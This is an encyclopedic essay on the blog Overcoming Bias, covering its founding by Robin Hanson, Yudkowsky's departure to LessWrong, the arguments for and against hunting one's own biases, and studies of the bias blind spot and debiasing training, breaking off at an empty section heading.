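# Overcoming Bias and the norm of hunting for one's own biases

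## The blog, its authors and its split from LessWrong

Overcoming Bias is a blog about the mistakes people make in forming their beliefs and how they might make fewer. The economist Robin Hanson started it in November 2006 as a group project hosted by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, wrote most of the early posts. Yudkowsky left in early 2009 to found the discussion site LessWrong. Hanson kept the blog going, and it turned twenty in November 2026.

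The "bias" in Overcoming Bias is cognitive bias, a tendency of human thinking to err in a predictable direction. Someone who guesses the weights of parcels is making random errors if the guesses are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but has a bias if they are nearly always too low. Anyone who knows about the bias can, in principle, correct for it by adding a little to each guess. Ignorance is different from both because more information cures it.

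Overconfidence is an everyday example of bias. In the blog's first week, Hanson wrote about students who admitted to cheating, lying and theft. Even so, 75% of them thought they were more ethical than their peers, according to the summary in LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*. Only half of a group can be above its median, so many of those students must have overrated themselves.

The idea comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who from around 1970 ran experiments on how people estimate probabilities and quantities. They found that people use rules of thumb, or heuristics. For instance, people judge how common a thing is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works, but it makes plane crashes seem more frequent than they are. Psychologists call the research that followed the heuristics and biases programme. The introduction to LessWrong later credited it with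 exposing "dozens of major flaws in human reasoning".

### The founding post

Hanson opened the blog on 20 November 2006 with a short post called *How To Join*. Another blogger copied out most of it three days later, in *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), so the wording does go back to the launch. (Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, and several of the first authors were known for such views.)

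The text on Overcoming Bias starts from the question "How can we better believe what is true?" Hanson granted that it helps to seek out and study relevant information, but he saw two obstacles in our minds. They are "full of natural tendencies to bias our beliefs", such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. They also tend to persuade us that we know about these biases and "have adequately corrected" for them when we have not.

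The claim about false reassurance is the more troubling of the two. If biased people usually feel that they have already corrected their biases, they have no reason to look for them, and their feeling of having been fair is poor evidence that they were. Without that false reassurance, they could deal with each bias as they came across it.

Hanson proposed spending "a bit less effort on each specific topic" and a bit more on the general topic of how to be less biased. He did not ask anyone to stop arguing about medicine or politics until they had dealt with their own biases. He described the forum as a place to discuss "whether and how" people might escape the problem, which leaves open the possibility that they cannot.

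Hanson also did not expect people to correct their biases by introspection alone. His list of subjects for the blog began with common patterns of bias and self-deception, then went on to statistical and other formal methods of analysis, computing and data-gathering aids, and social institutions that might discourage bias and encourage its correction. Most of these remedies operate outside the mind of the person who needs them. In a betting market on elections, for example, wishful thinking costs people money even if they never notice it. A later statement of the blog's purpose, which nameandnature (2008), a reader with his own blog, copied out for his friends, also included both individual and social remedies: once we know the common errors, we could "work around them ourselves, or build social structures for smarter groups".

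The blog's banner showed a detail from John William Waterhouse's 1891 painting *Ulysses and the Sirens*. In Homer's story, the Sirens sing so beautifully that sailors steer towards them and die. Ulysses wants to hear the song and live, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The picture fits the blog's concern with one's own biases because Ulysses predicts that his judgement will fail and, while it is still sound, arranges for his crew to restrain him.

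### The authors and their host

According to his biography on George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page, Hanson had spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA and held master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science. Since 1988 he had worked on prediction markets, in which people trade bets on future events and the going price serves as a forecast. One of them, the Policy Analysis Market, was a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and caused an uproar in the press in 2003. In a short memoir reposted by Midas Oracle, a blog about prediction markets, Hanson wrote that the uproar helped him win tenure in 2005 because his colleagues liked "my being denounced by Senators". Tenure left him free to start blogging, and at about the same time he became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute. Prediction markets are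 a kind of institution, and his eighteen years of designing them help to explain why the founding post mentions institutions.

The Future of Humanity Institute was barely a year old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it at Oxford in 2005 to work on what it called "big-picture questions for human civilization". According to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, its first funding was a small part of the more than £70 million that the entrepreneur James Martin gave the university, and was enough to pay a few people for three years. One of them, Anders Sandberg, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) three interests that took shape in the early years: human enhancement, risks of global catastrophe, and how to think well about such uncertain matters. A blog on bias suited the last of these, although Sandberg counts it as outreach,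 not research. The institute lent the blog its name but disclaimed the opinions published there.

After years of friction over administration, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, while the blog was still running.

Yudkowsky, who was self-taught, was 27 when the blog began. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit founded in July 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main concern there was how to build an AI that was smarter than people but still friendly to them. One reader, nameandnature, was unsure whether this concern was silly but still recommended Yudkowsky's posts as clear and incisive. nameandnature also complained that Yudkowsky sometimes covered old ground and needed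 his commenters to point it out.

The early list of contributors had 21 names, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. They included Bostrom and Sandberg from the institute, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, the philosopher Michael Huemer, and Hal Finney, a developer of encryption software who would receive the first bitcoin payment in 2009. The contributors disagreed on some things from the start, and within a week Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky had each published a different account of what the word "bias" should mean.

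In those weeks Hanson and Finney wrote much more of the blog than Yudkowsky did. The LessWrong Wiki lists 48 posts from 20 November to 14 December 2006, of which Hanson wrote 24, Finney nine and Yudkowsky five. A year later, by Yudkowsky's count in *Misc Meta* (2007), eight people had contributed ten posts or more. They included Andrew Gelman, a statistician, and Stuart Armstrong, whom the institute later hired to work on AI safety.

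### The split of 2009

The balance between the blog's two main authors changed in August 2007, when Yudkowsky began posting every day. He explains in *Overcoming Bias*, a page on his own website, that he suspected a daily deadline would make him write faster, and he calls the experiment "a smashing success". In November 2007 alone he wrote 40,965 words of posts.

Neither man could keep this up indefinitely. On 17 November 2008 Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whither OB*, told readers that Hanson planned to post less once the two of them had finished a debate about AI self-improvement, and that he himself was far behind schedule and needed to move on. The blog was then getting more than a quarter of a million page views a month. Yudkowsky saw three directions for it:

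- find enough good authors to keep up a post a day, perhaps seven people writing once a week each;
- turn it into a community site where anyone could post, readers voted, and editors promoted the best work to a front page;
- close it to new posts and keep the archive online.

He favoured fewer posts on Overcoming Bias and a separate community site alongside it. He wrote that launching "an online rationalist community" felt premature, but he wanted to try. One argument for letting more people post was that the most popular post in the blog's history, about a professor who slipped one false statement into every lecture, was by Kai Chang rather than either of the main authors. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute both offered to pay for software if necessary.

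Most of the readers who answered were content with fewer posts, and several said they already could not keep up. They were less sure about the community. One described the blog as the "Robin and Eliezer show" with occasional guests and doubted that it could survive as anything else. Others thought voting had rewarded groupthink on Digg and Reddit, and asked for human moderators.

In January 2009 Yudkowsky announced that all new posts would appear on the new site and that the editors would promote the best of them to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as its front page. By late February he, Hanson and Bostrom had changed the plan, and the two became sister sites with separate front pages. A trial version of LessWrong went live on 26 February, but only administrators could post until 5 March. This probably explains why some accounts date the site to February while others, such as the history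 on the EA Forum, give early March.

Yudkowsky moved his old posts to LessWrong to give the new site some initial content. The Future of Humanity Institute lent its name to LessWrong too, so the separation was friendly and, for a while, incomplete. The sites differed in who could write for them. To write for Overcoming Bias, a would-be author had to send Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay and wait for his decision. On LessWrong, users voted every post and comment up or down, and anyone with enough points could publish without approval, although editors still chose what went on the front page. The stated subject also shifted slightly, from correcting bias to "refining the art of human rationality".

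### Hanson's blog since then

Overcoming Bias had moved beyond its original subject even before the split. The founding post allowed other topics only so far as they illustrated important biases, but according to the blog's *About* page, its range had widened by early 2009, and Hanson then made it "his wide-ranging personal blog". By December 2011 the blog's description, as quoted by a blogger in *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011), listed "honesty, signaling, disagreement, forecasting, and the far future" but no longer mentioned bias.

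In 2012 Hanson brought in three co-bloggers so that he would have time to write a book. Carl Shulman had been on the contributors' list since 2006 and later wrote with Bostrom on the moral standing of digital minds. Katja Grace later helped start AI Impacts, which collects experts' forecasts about AI, and Rob Wiblin became known as a podcast host for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. After about a year, in 2013, Hanson decided that he had changed his working habits and went back to writing the blog alone.

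Hanson then published his two books for a general audience: *The Age of Em* (2016), on a future economy of copied human minds, and *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler, on the motives people hide from others and from themselves. The second book is closer to the blog's original theme, as is the blog's present motto. In *About*, Hanson gives the blog's subject as the real reasons for people's beliefs and actions, "why we pretend otherwise", how we might improve, and what our descendants might do "if they don't all die". The blog is now on the newsletter platform Substack, where it has tens of thousands of subscribers.

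In 2026 Hanson's main subject is cultural drift, by which he means change in a society's shared values without feedback to show whether the new values work. He sees it as the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility. Of the twelve posts that Hanson (2026) published between 18 September and 26 October, ten were about culture and morality. In the other two, he asked why aliens might visit Earth and urged readers not to treat AIs as an alien out-group. He opened a post on 15 October by warning that, unless we find new ways to adapt, "our civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely". He began the next day's post by conceding that individuals often have good reasons to indulge in delusions, which seems at odds with the question he asked in 2006.

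## Why look for your own biases: the argument and the objections

### What counts as a bias

Early on, Hanson remarked in passing on the blog that bias is "just avoidable systematic error". Bostrom, in *What exactly is bias?* (2006), objected to the word "avoidable". A woman who overrates herself and has never heard of overconfidence could avoid the error only by learning something new. If that makes her biased, then Socrates was biased for not knowing about evolution. If she learns about overconfidence and still cannot stop overrating herself, her error has become unavoidable, yet Bostrom would still call it a bias.

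He tentatively defined a bias as a non-rational factor that systematically pushes a person's beliefs about some subject in one direction. This definition depends on where a belief comes from, so a biased belief can still be true. Someone may think highly of herself only because evolution gave people a drive to impress others, and she may happen to be right. Someone else may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly without any bias, because he reasons well from a plausible but false assumption.

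In *What's a Bias, Again?*, Yudkowsky began with the goal of truth and asked what gets in its way. He distinguished obstacles such as costly information and limited computing power from biases, which he defined as errors that come from "the shape of our own mental machinery", which all humans share. Plato's ignorance of general relativity was not a bias, but if a universal instinct for self-promotion led him to think that philosophers like himself would make the best kings, then he was biased, whether or not anyone had warned him. Yudkowsky added that some biases may be impossible to correct. In a comment on *What's a Bias?*, a version of the same essay, Hanson found the idea "damn hard" to define precisely and decided to work from examples.

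The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason, explained on Econlib (2007) why it helps to talk about bias even though the real problem is error. A bias is an identifiable tendency to make certain kinds of error. Telling people to fight error is like telling investors to buy low and sell high, whereas naming a bias is like telling them when prices tend to be low. In an exchange under the post that illustrates this, a reader pointed out that physicists' measurements of fundamental constants often fall outside the margins of error of earlier ones, and that it can be impossible to work out why. Hanson advised widening the margins, which a physicist can do without knowing the cause.

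Bias can also be harmless. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel distinguished a mere tendency towards a particular perspective from a tendency that stops people from achieving their goals (*In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?*, 2008). Similarly, the philosopher Thomas Kelly, in his book *Bias*, distinguishes calling a referee biased, which is a criticism, from calling a coin biased, which is not. Goertzel measured harm by a person's goals and Yudkowsky measured it by truth, so their standards conflict when a false belief is useful.

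### The argument from disagreement

In August 2007 another economist, Arnold Kling, published a summary on Econlib (2007) of a short keynote talk by Hanson. According to the summary, Hanson argued that if you have a cause, other people will disagree with you, if only about how much the cause matters, and that they are usually "more right than you think they are". You could therefore be wrong, and he argued that you should try to reduce the chance of that before you attach yourself to the cause. Kling ended the summary by asking whether overcoming bias should therefore be "your number one cause".

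Opponents can be "more right than you think" and still be less likely to be right than you are. A campaigner who gives her opponents a 5% chance of being right, when 20% would be fair, is still probably right herself. Hanson granted in the comments that how much she should worry depends on the size of such errors. If biases were usually small, people could reasonably pay them little attention, but he thought this was hard to defend if biases in choosing causes are usually large. As evidence that people underrate their opponents, *In bias, meta is max* (Hanson, 2008) cited a review in *Science*, which found that people readily see bias in others' judgements and deny it in their own.

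The talk drew on a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Cowen and Hanson explain it with a story in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). John and Mary, at different windows, see a car speed away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Each should treat the other's opinion as evidence of what the other saw. They trade opinions until neither opinion changes any more. Their opinions are then common knowledge, which means that each knows both opinions, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Aumann showed that the two opinions must then be the same.

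To prove this, suppose John's final estimate of the car's age is X years and Mary's is Y. Let C be the set of all possible situations in which these estimates are common knowledge. John's reasons may differ across C. He may have seen the car clearly in one situation and know a lot about cars in another. But his estimate is X in every part of C, so his average over all of C is also X. Likewise, Mary's average is Y. Each average is what John or Mary would estimate knowing only that the situation is in C. If they would believe the same thing given the same information, the two averages must be equal, so X = Y.

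Real people do not behave like this. If John says the car is six years old and Mary then says three, she can usually predict that his next estimate will be above three. If he were making full use of her opinion, she could not predict whether his next estimate would be above or below hers.

The result holds approximately even if John and Mary are not perfectly rational, but they do need a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities before receiving any information. People with different priors can disagree for ever without contradicting themselves, and theorists dispute whether it is rational for priors to differ. Cowen and Hanson therefore asked whether people live up to the standards they apply to others. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise such self-flattery in others, yet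 most disagreements seem to depend on it. John thinks, with little evidence, that he reasons better than Mary, and she thinks the reverse. Cowen and Hanson call such disagreements dishonest, although both sides may sincerely believe what they say.

Cowen and Hanson also estimated how many people could be free of the fault. If one in 10,000 of two billion people were free of it, and each person had 100 long conversations with others chosen at random, about 1,000 pairs of fault-free people should have met, recognised each other and stopped disagreeing in this way. They knew of no such pairs, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships. They concluded that hardly anyone has good grounds for thinking himself an exception, and that they had "no general recipe" for becoming one.

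The theorem gives only partial support to Hanson's talk. Someone who accepts it could simply move towards other people's opinions and continue working for the cause. Cowen and Hanson remark in a footnote that it would seem to take little effort to stop disagreeing. They also warn that people may look only for signs of self-deception that count against their opponents, so further discussion of the topic may work just as well. To justify putting bias first, Hanson needed to show that studying it reduces error with less effort than listening or arguing does.

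Overcoming bias is also a cause, and most people do not rank it first. By Hanson's own reasoning, they are more right about this than he thinks. Kling wrote that neither he nor Cowen accepted the argument, but added, "But we could be wrong." Anyone who stops to check the case for overcoming bias is already doing what Hanson recommends, so the objection does not refute him. But such checking could go on indefinitely, which counts against making overcoming bias the number one cause. The objection does not undermine the founding post's request for "a bit less effort" on each topic.

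One of Kling's readers worried that if only reasonable people leave their causes to work on their biases, unreasonable causes will keep all their supporters. The same reader noted that some disputes, such as security versus liberty, depend more on what people value than on facts. The theorem extends to such disputes only if the people involved believe that moral questions have correct answers.

### The argument from general errors

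Hanson restated his case later that month in *Is Overcoming Bias Important?* (2007), this time without relying on disagreement. He gave seven premises:

1. Our beliefs contain many errors.
2. Reducing error is important enough to justify substantial costs.
3. Some causes of error are specific to one context and others are general.
4. Many general tendencies to err are stable and identifiable, alongside a great many specific causes.
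5. By thinking about the causes of error, we can look for changes to our habits of thought and our institutions that would reduce it.
6. For a substantial fraction of these causes, workable changes exist.
7. It is often more cost-effective to find and make changes for general tendencies than for specific errors.

He concluded that we should be willing to pay substantial costs to study and correct general tendencies to err.

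The premise that error is worth reducing is a value judgement, and dividing the causes of error into general and specific is mostly a way of sorting them. The other premises are empirical. Few people would deny that we make many errors, and Kahneman and Tversky's experiments support the claim that some tendencies are stable. The dispute is about whether workable corrections exist and whether general ones take less effort. Hanson's optimism is understandable, because someone who learned to be less overconfident could use the skill on every subject. But he gave no evidence for either claim, and experiments are needed to find out whether people can correct their biases.

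Hanson also complained that his critics had exaggerated his position, and attributed this to a "confident proposer bias". The complaint was only partly fair. When he quoted Kling's summary of the talk, he left out its last line, about the "number one cause". He also blamed his opponents' disagreement on their bias, which is the habit that the review in *Science* describes.

### Other sources of error

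In *How important is overcoming bias?* (2007), Cowen called Hanson's view true but empty, since any complaint can be turned into a complaint about error. He preferred an analogy with statistics, where a biased estimator is only one of several problems, along with lazy researchers, too little data and inefficient estimators.

Simple arithmetic supports his point. Statisticians often score an estimator by its mean squared error, the average of its squared errors, where lower is better. This equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures random scatter and is the square of the standard deviation. Suppose one person's guesses of a parcel's weight are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 grams. Their score is 0 + 100 = 100. Another person guesses 3 grams too low on average, with a standard deviation of 5 grams. Their score is 9 + 25 = 34, which is much better despite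 the bias. Removing that bias would lower their score by only 9, whereas the first person would lower theirs by 75 by reducing their standard deviation to 5 grams.

The order reverses if each person guesses the same parcel many times and takes the average. If the random errors are independent, averaging n guesses divides the variance by n but leaves the bias unchanged. With nine guesses the unbiased person is slightly ahead, at 11.1 against 11.8, and with a hundred the lead grows to 1 against 9.25. Cowen's point is therefore strongest for a single judgement by one person. When many people's judgements are combined, as in an election, their random errors tend to cancel out but a bias they share does not.

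Hanson replied that he had never called bias the only problem. His premises mention "general error trends", a phrase broad enough to include some of Cowen's other problems, such as laziness. A commenter on Bostrom's post had already counted laziness as a bias. But the more kinds of error the argument covers, the closer it comes to the truism Cowen complained of.

Cowen called the blog one of a dozen "must reads", but for a different reason. He thought it valuable for a small group of clever people to push one unusual method as far as it would go, so long as other people were there to check the results. He would have renamed the blog "Reaping the Fruits of Bias". In September Hanson replied with *Tyler Finds Overcoming Bias Is important, For Others* (2007). Cowen had just asked other people to overcome a bias, by urging those who follow the Federal Reserve not to turn the subprime mortgage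 crisis into a simple story with villains.

Kling discussed the seven premises on Econlib (2007) the same month. He compared the search for truth to a parlour game in which a player guesses and hears "warmer" or "colder". Someone who makes many biased guesses in half an hour may get closer to the answer than someone who makes a single unbiased guess. The exception is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, because a player who hears "colder" as "warmer" gains nothing from more guesses. Kling thought that this bias deserved "eternal vigilance" and that getting rid of the others might not be worth it.

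Adrian Tschoegl, a former infantry officer, gave a case where a deliberate bias helps. An artillery observer who does not know the range can aim the first shot well beyond the target, then keep halving the distance between shots. On average this reaches the target faster than starting from a best guess and adjusting in small steps. But as another reader pointed out, the observer can see where the shells land. People arguing about why infant mortality in the United States is high get no such feedback. Kling's method suits questions that get quick and clear answers, and many questions about causes do not. Even where the method works, he asks people to watch for one of their own biases, so he accepts a narrow form of the norm.

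### Useful illusions

Cowen also objected that people need some of their biases. In his book *Discover Your Inner Economist*, which Hanson quotes in *Only Losers Overcome Bias* (2007), he argued that happy couples remember their past as better than it was, and that people who feel good about themselves achieve more, whether or not the feeling is deserved. Depressed people tend to see their own standing more accurately, though Cowen thought cause and effect probably ran both ways. If a pill could cure self-deception, he would advise against taking it. He recommended keeping self-deception as a general buffer and overcoming it "selectively for specific problems".

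Hanson compared this to telling a bookish teenager to take up cars and clothes because popular children like them. He argued that no one can eliminate all bias, so how miserable a person without any would be is irrelevant. People who want to overcome more bias than usual may have unusual tastes or abilities that make it worthwhile for them, and the benefits may take a long time to appear. This is a fair defence of the blog's readers, but it concedes a good deal, because it justifies only a minority's preference, whereas Hanson's talk had addressed anyone with a cause.

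Cowen and Hanson argued the point directly under Caplan's Econlib post. Cowen wrote that "Bias motivates", and that a less biased Caplan would be less motivated. Hanson asked whether there was "any evidence whatsoever" that less biased people lacked motivation. Yet three years earlier, he and Cowen had written that unreasonably optimistic scientists may work harder, and that salesmen sell more when they believe in the product. Several academics had told them that trying to disagree less would risk "paralyzing self-doubt".

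Later work partly supports Cowen. *The evolution of misbelief*, a 2009 paper by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett, considered which false beliefs evolution might have favoured in their own right, and accepted only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of oneself. Philosophers still disagree about whether self-deception is good for people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*. Even if a rosy view of one's marriage is useful, a rosy view of a medical treatment may not be.

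A belief can also help the person who holds it while making everyone else worse informed. *The Social Roots of Irrationality*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, describes how communities reward people who find justifications for shared beliefs and shun those who challenge them. Anyone who gives up such a belief is personally worse off. When Hanson granted in October 2026 that individuals often have good reasons for their delusions, his examples were superstition, astrology, religion and a sense of personal destiny, which go well beyond a flattering self-image. He can still hold that truth matters to a society, but it is then harder to argue that looking for biases is in each person's own interest.

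### Values, limited minds and practical skills

Caplan mostly agreed with Hanson but pointed out that truer beliefs do not always lead to better actions. If the Nazis had held badly biased beliefs about how to commit mass murder, they would have killed fewer people. He thought most voters in modern Western countries mean well enough for less biased beliefs to produce better policies. This limit is sensible but hard to apply to oneself, since people with bad values rarely think they have them.

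Goertzel was more concerned that examining one's biases takes time away from everything else. In his view, the brain can learn so much in a lifetime only because evolution has biased it towards the kinds of problem that humans meet. In theory, a mind with vast computing power should use probability theory to decide what to do, but the theorems do not show which shortcuts a small mind should take.

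Goertzel still thought that people should correct harmful biases, using a method that suits the problem. If the answer depends on a few clear facts, they should calculate, as professional gamblers do. If it depends on many half-conscious experiences that are hard to separate, they may do better to put themselves in many different situations than to analyse their own thinking. The founding post also looked beyond introspection, to statistics and institutions, but it did not list wider experience.

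In *What are the optimal biases to overcome?* (2012), the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz doubted that the famous biases were the ones that mattered most. He argued that Kahneman and Tversky chose the biases that were easiest to prove because they wanted to convince other academics that people were irrational. In one experiment, the spin of a roulette wheel influenced people's estimates about African countries. This was clearly irrational, but errors of that kind do not ruin many lives. Swartz thought that procrastination and fear more often stop ordinary people from getting what they want. Cowen had similarly written in 2007 that laziness, fear and even an "inadequate love of Sichuan chili peppers" were often more important problems than bias.

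Swartz's example was Yudkowsky's own nonprofit, which struggled for years until Luke Muehlhauser became its executive director. Muehlhauser was still learning techniques of rationality from Yudkowsky, so he was hardly better at avoiding the standard biases. He bought *Nonprofits for Dummies* and followed its advice. If a cheap guide to one task did more than years of studying bias, that counts against Hanson's claim that general corrections often achieve more for the effort, though it is only one case. Swartz also advised people to look at their situation objectively and list their biggest problems, but someone with a strong bias may be unable to do that. Muehlhauser himself blamed the earlier neglect on "a gap in general rationality".

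## Whether people can find and correct their own biases

Hanson's case depends on the untested premise that people can correct many of their biases. Months before he made this case in August 2007, he and Yudkowsky had both warned on the blog that ideas about bias are easy to misuse.

### Knowledge of bias as ammunition

Yudkowsky gave his warning that April in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He had once told his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He added that she should apply this to herself too. She said she would "use it all the time". An acquaintance who learned the same fact decided that experts were untrustworthy, then trusted his own complicated forecast. Yudkowsky also told him that clever people are good at arguing away evidence they dislike. The next time they disagreed, the man accused Yudkowsky of doing that,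 without naming a flaw in his argument. Yudkowsky called this a "Fully General Counterargument" because it works equally well against true and false conclusions.

His evidence was an experiment by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. People with strong political views rated arguments for their own side more highly, even when the researchers encouraged them to be objective. They put more time and effort into attacking opposing arguments and, given the choice, looked for sources that agreed with them. A balanced set of arguments made their views more extreme. All these effects were stronger in people who knew a lot about politics. Taber and Lodge called this the sophistication effect and attributed it to knowledgeable people having more ammunition.

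The experiment supports only part of Yudkowsky's claim, because knowing about politics is different from knowing about bias, and his evidence on the latter was a handful of anecdotes. Later work also counts against the broader idea that mental skill makes people more one-sided. A review by Stanovich (2013) found that intelligence had very little to do with the size of myside bias, a form of confirmation bias in which people find and favour arguments for their own position. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) cites several studies in which people who are good with numbers tend to be less biased, including one from 2024 which found that numeracy does not polarise judgements about climate change. Intelligence therefore seems not to make one-sided thinking worse, but it offers little protection either.

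Hanson warned in January 2007 about bias stories, which attribute an opponent's disagreement to bias rather than to his reasons. In a passage that Kling quoted on Econlib, Hanson argued that each side in a controversy needs such a story. Without one, onlookers would see reasonable people on both sides and wonder why they should prefer either. He thought people are "not critical enough" about these stories. Kling's example was the claim that a researcher's findings are suspect because of who funds him. The funding may be a good reason to check the findings, but it does not show they are wrong, and the other side's researchers usually have funders too.

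In June 2008 Hanson wrote that being more aware of biases makes us more inclined to blame other people's biases for a disagreement. The *Science* review he cited does not quite support this. The passage he quoted attributes this habit to people's faith in their own objectivity and does not compare people who know about biases with people who do not.

Yudkowsky continued to teach people about bias but changed the order in which he taught it. In his next lecture, he introduced the subject with a simple example, then spent thirty minutes on confirmation bias and the ways clever people argue themselves into error. He resolved never to mention overconfidence again without that preparation. This was a sensible precaution, but he did not report whether it worked.

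### The bias blind spot

The founding post claimed that people feel they have corrected their biases when they have not. Psychologists have studied a similar tendency, called the bias blind spot, in which people think they are less biased than others.

In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich asked people to read short descriptions of biases and rate how prone they and the average person were to each. People rated themselves as less prone to every bias. The gap was larger among those who reported higher scores on university entrance exams and those who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. When the researchers tested people for the actual biases, those with a large gap were generally no less biased than anyone else.

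The *New Yorker* covered the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A LessWrong user objected in *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, noting that West and his colleagues had twice written that most biases are weaker in people of higher ability. Hanson's summary was closer to the study. In *The smart are more biased to think they are less biased*, he imagined a clever person who rejects an expert consensus because he thinks the experts suffer from biases A, B and C. This person thinks he has avoided those biases because he can name them and has excellent test scores.

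Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, ran two experiments with 1,057 adults in the United States and Canada. They measured ability with a reasoning test instead of asking people to recall their exam results. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 653 people in the first experiment rated their own proneness to bias at 4.20 on average and the average respondent's at 4.73. The 404 people in the second gave 4.36 and 4.84. In both experiments, the gap between the two ratings, which is the blind spot, correlated with ability at 0.20, so differences in ability account for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in the blind spot.

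The second experiment also tested six biases directly. People of higher ability were less prone to three of them:

- anchoring, in which a number one has just seen pulls an estimate towards it;
- outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it happened to turn out;
- belief bias, in which people accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable.

Ability made no significant difference to the other three biases, so clever people were not more biased in general. But their higher opinion of themselves did not match their performance either. For five of the six biases, people with a larger blind spot about a bias were no less prone to it.

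It is also unclear how much of the blind spot is a mistake about oneself. If everyone rated accurately, the average self-rating would equal the rating for the average respondent, so the gap shows that people are wrong about something, but they may be wrong about others. Participants read in the questionnaire that psychologists had found a tendency in people, then were asked whether the average respondent had it. Mandel and colleagues suspect that many just repeated what they had read. In the first experiment, 74% placed other people above the middle of the scale, while half placed themselves there. In an older study by Emily Pronin and colleagues, people thought themselves less biased than the average American but, on nearly every bias, no less biased than one of their parents.

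If this explanation is right, the blind spot is weaker evidence for Hanson's claim about false reassurance than it first appears. His practical advice is better supported, because whatever causes the gap, a person's sense of being unbiased is a very poor guide to whether she is.

### Training and test scores

Debiasing is any training, technique or institution meant to reduce a bias. It is easiest to show that training helps people do better on a test straight afterwards. It is harder to show that the improvement lasts, and harder still to show that it affects beliefs people care about.

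The broadest evidence on test scores comes from Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They found 54 randomised trials of debiasing in education, with 10,941 participants, and could combine results from 41. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Training hardly reduced some biases, such as judging how likely something is by how typical it looks. The true average effect may be smaller, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws in its method and there were some signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished.

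Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, compared 71 professional analysts with 118 master's students in related subjects. The analysts were more than half of those who assess risks such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents for one European government. Everyone filled in a questionnaire that measured whether they tested ideas by looking only for confirming evidence. They then heard a 15-minute lecture on bias, worked through a business case based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and filled in a second questionnaire in the same session.

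Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups, but even after training, the analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions on average. They were less biased than the students throughout, including on questions unrelated to their work, which the researchers had not expected.

Nearly half of the analysts and a tenth of the students said they already knew about cognitive biases. This knowledge had no significant effect on their scores before training, so this test showed neither the harm Yudkowsky feared nor a benefit. Their opinion of their own objectivity, as measured by the blind spot, was also unrelated to their confirmation bias, both before and after training.

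The main weakness of the study is that everyone received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the questionnaire. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021), a review of earlier research, describes evidence of such an effect. In one experiment, people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than just after watching it. Games designed to reduce bias had a larger effect.

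Bishop and colleagues tested a much longer course. They compared 113 students in two critical thinking classes with 284 in other introductory philosophy classes at the same American university. The critical thinking students learned five rules, such as not to infer a cause from a correlation alone and not to count money already spent as a reason to continue. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case that nearly everyone agreed on, and asked the class to commit to the rule. For the rest of the semester, students practised on harder cases, such as whether capital punishment deters crime. When they broke a rule, the teacher reminded them of the easy case. The course also used rhymes, including "If something impresses, it probably regresses", a reminder that more ordinary results tend to follow extreme ones.

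At the start and end of the semester, students rated how strongly certain facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). In one question, they rated how strongly a non-refundable $500 deposit on a beach house supported going there, for a man who now preferred the mountains. The trained students' average rating fell from 5.37 to 1.41, while the other students' stayed at about 5.5. The trained students also improved greatly on three other rules. The exception was the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which few students in either group had accepted at the start.

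These effects are several times larger than the average in the meta-analysis. A semester of practice with feedback could plausibly explain the difference, but so could the study's design. Students chose their own classes, a single question measured each bias, and one of the researchers taught the course. Students who choose a critical thinking class may be more eager to learn the subject, though that alone could hardly explain such a large change.

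The researchers also checked whether students had just learned to reject everything, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry about general counterarguments. They added two questions in which the facts did support the conclusion. Trained students still mostly accepted these conclusions, though they were slightly more sceptical than the other students. This is reassuring, but Yudkowsky was worried about people who are sceptical only of conclusions they dislike. Few of the students are likely to have had strong feelings about the topics in the questions, such as a crime law in Moldova.

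### Whether the effects last and carry over

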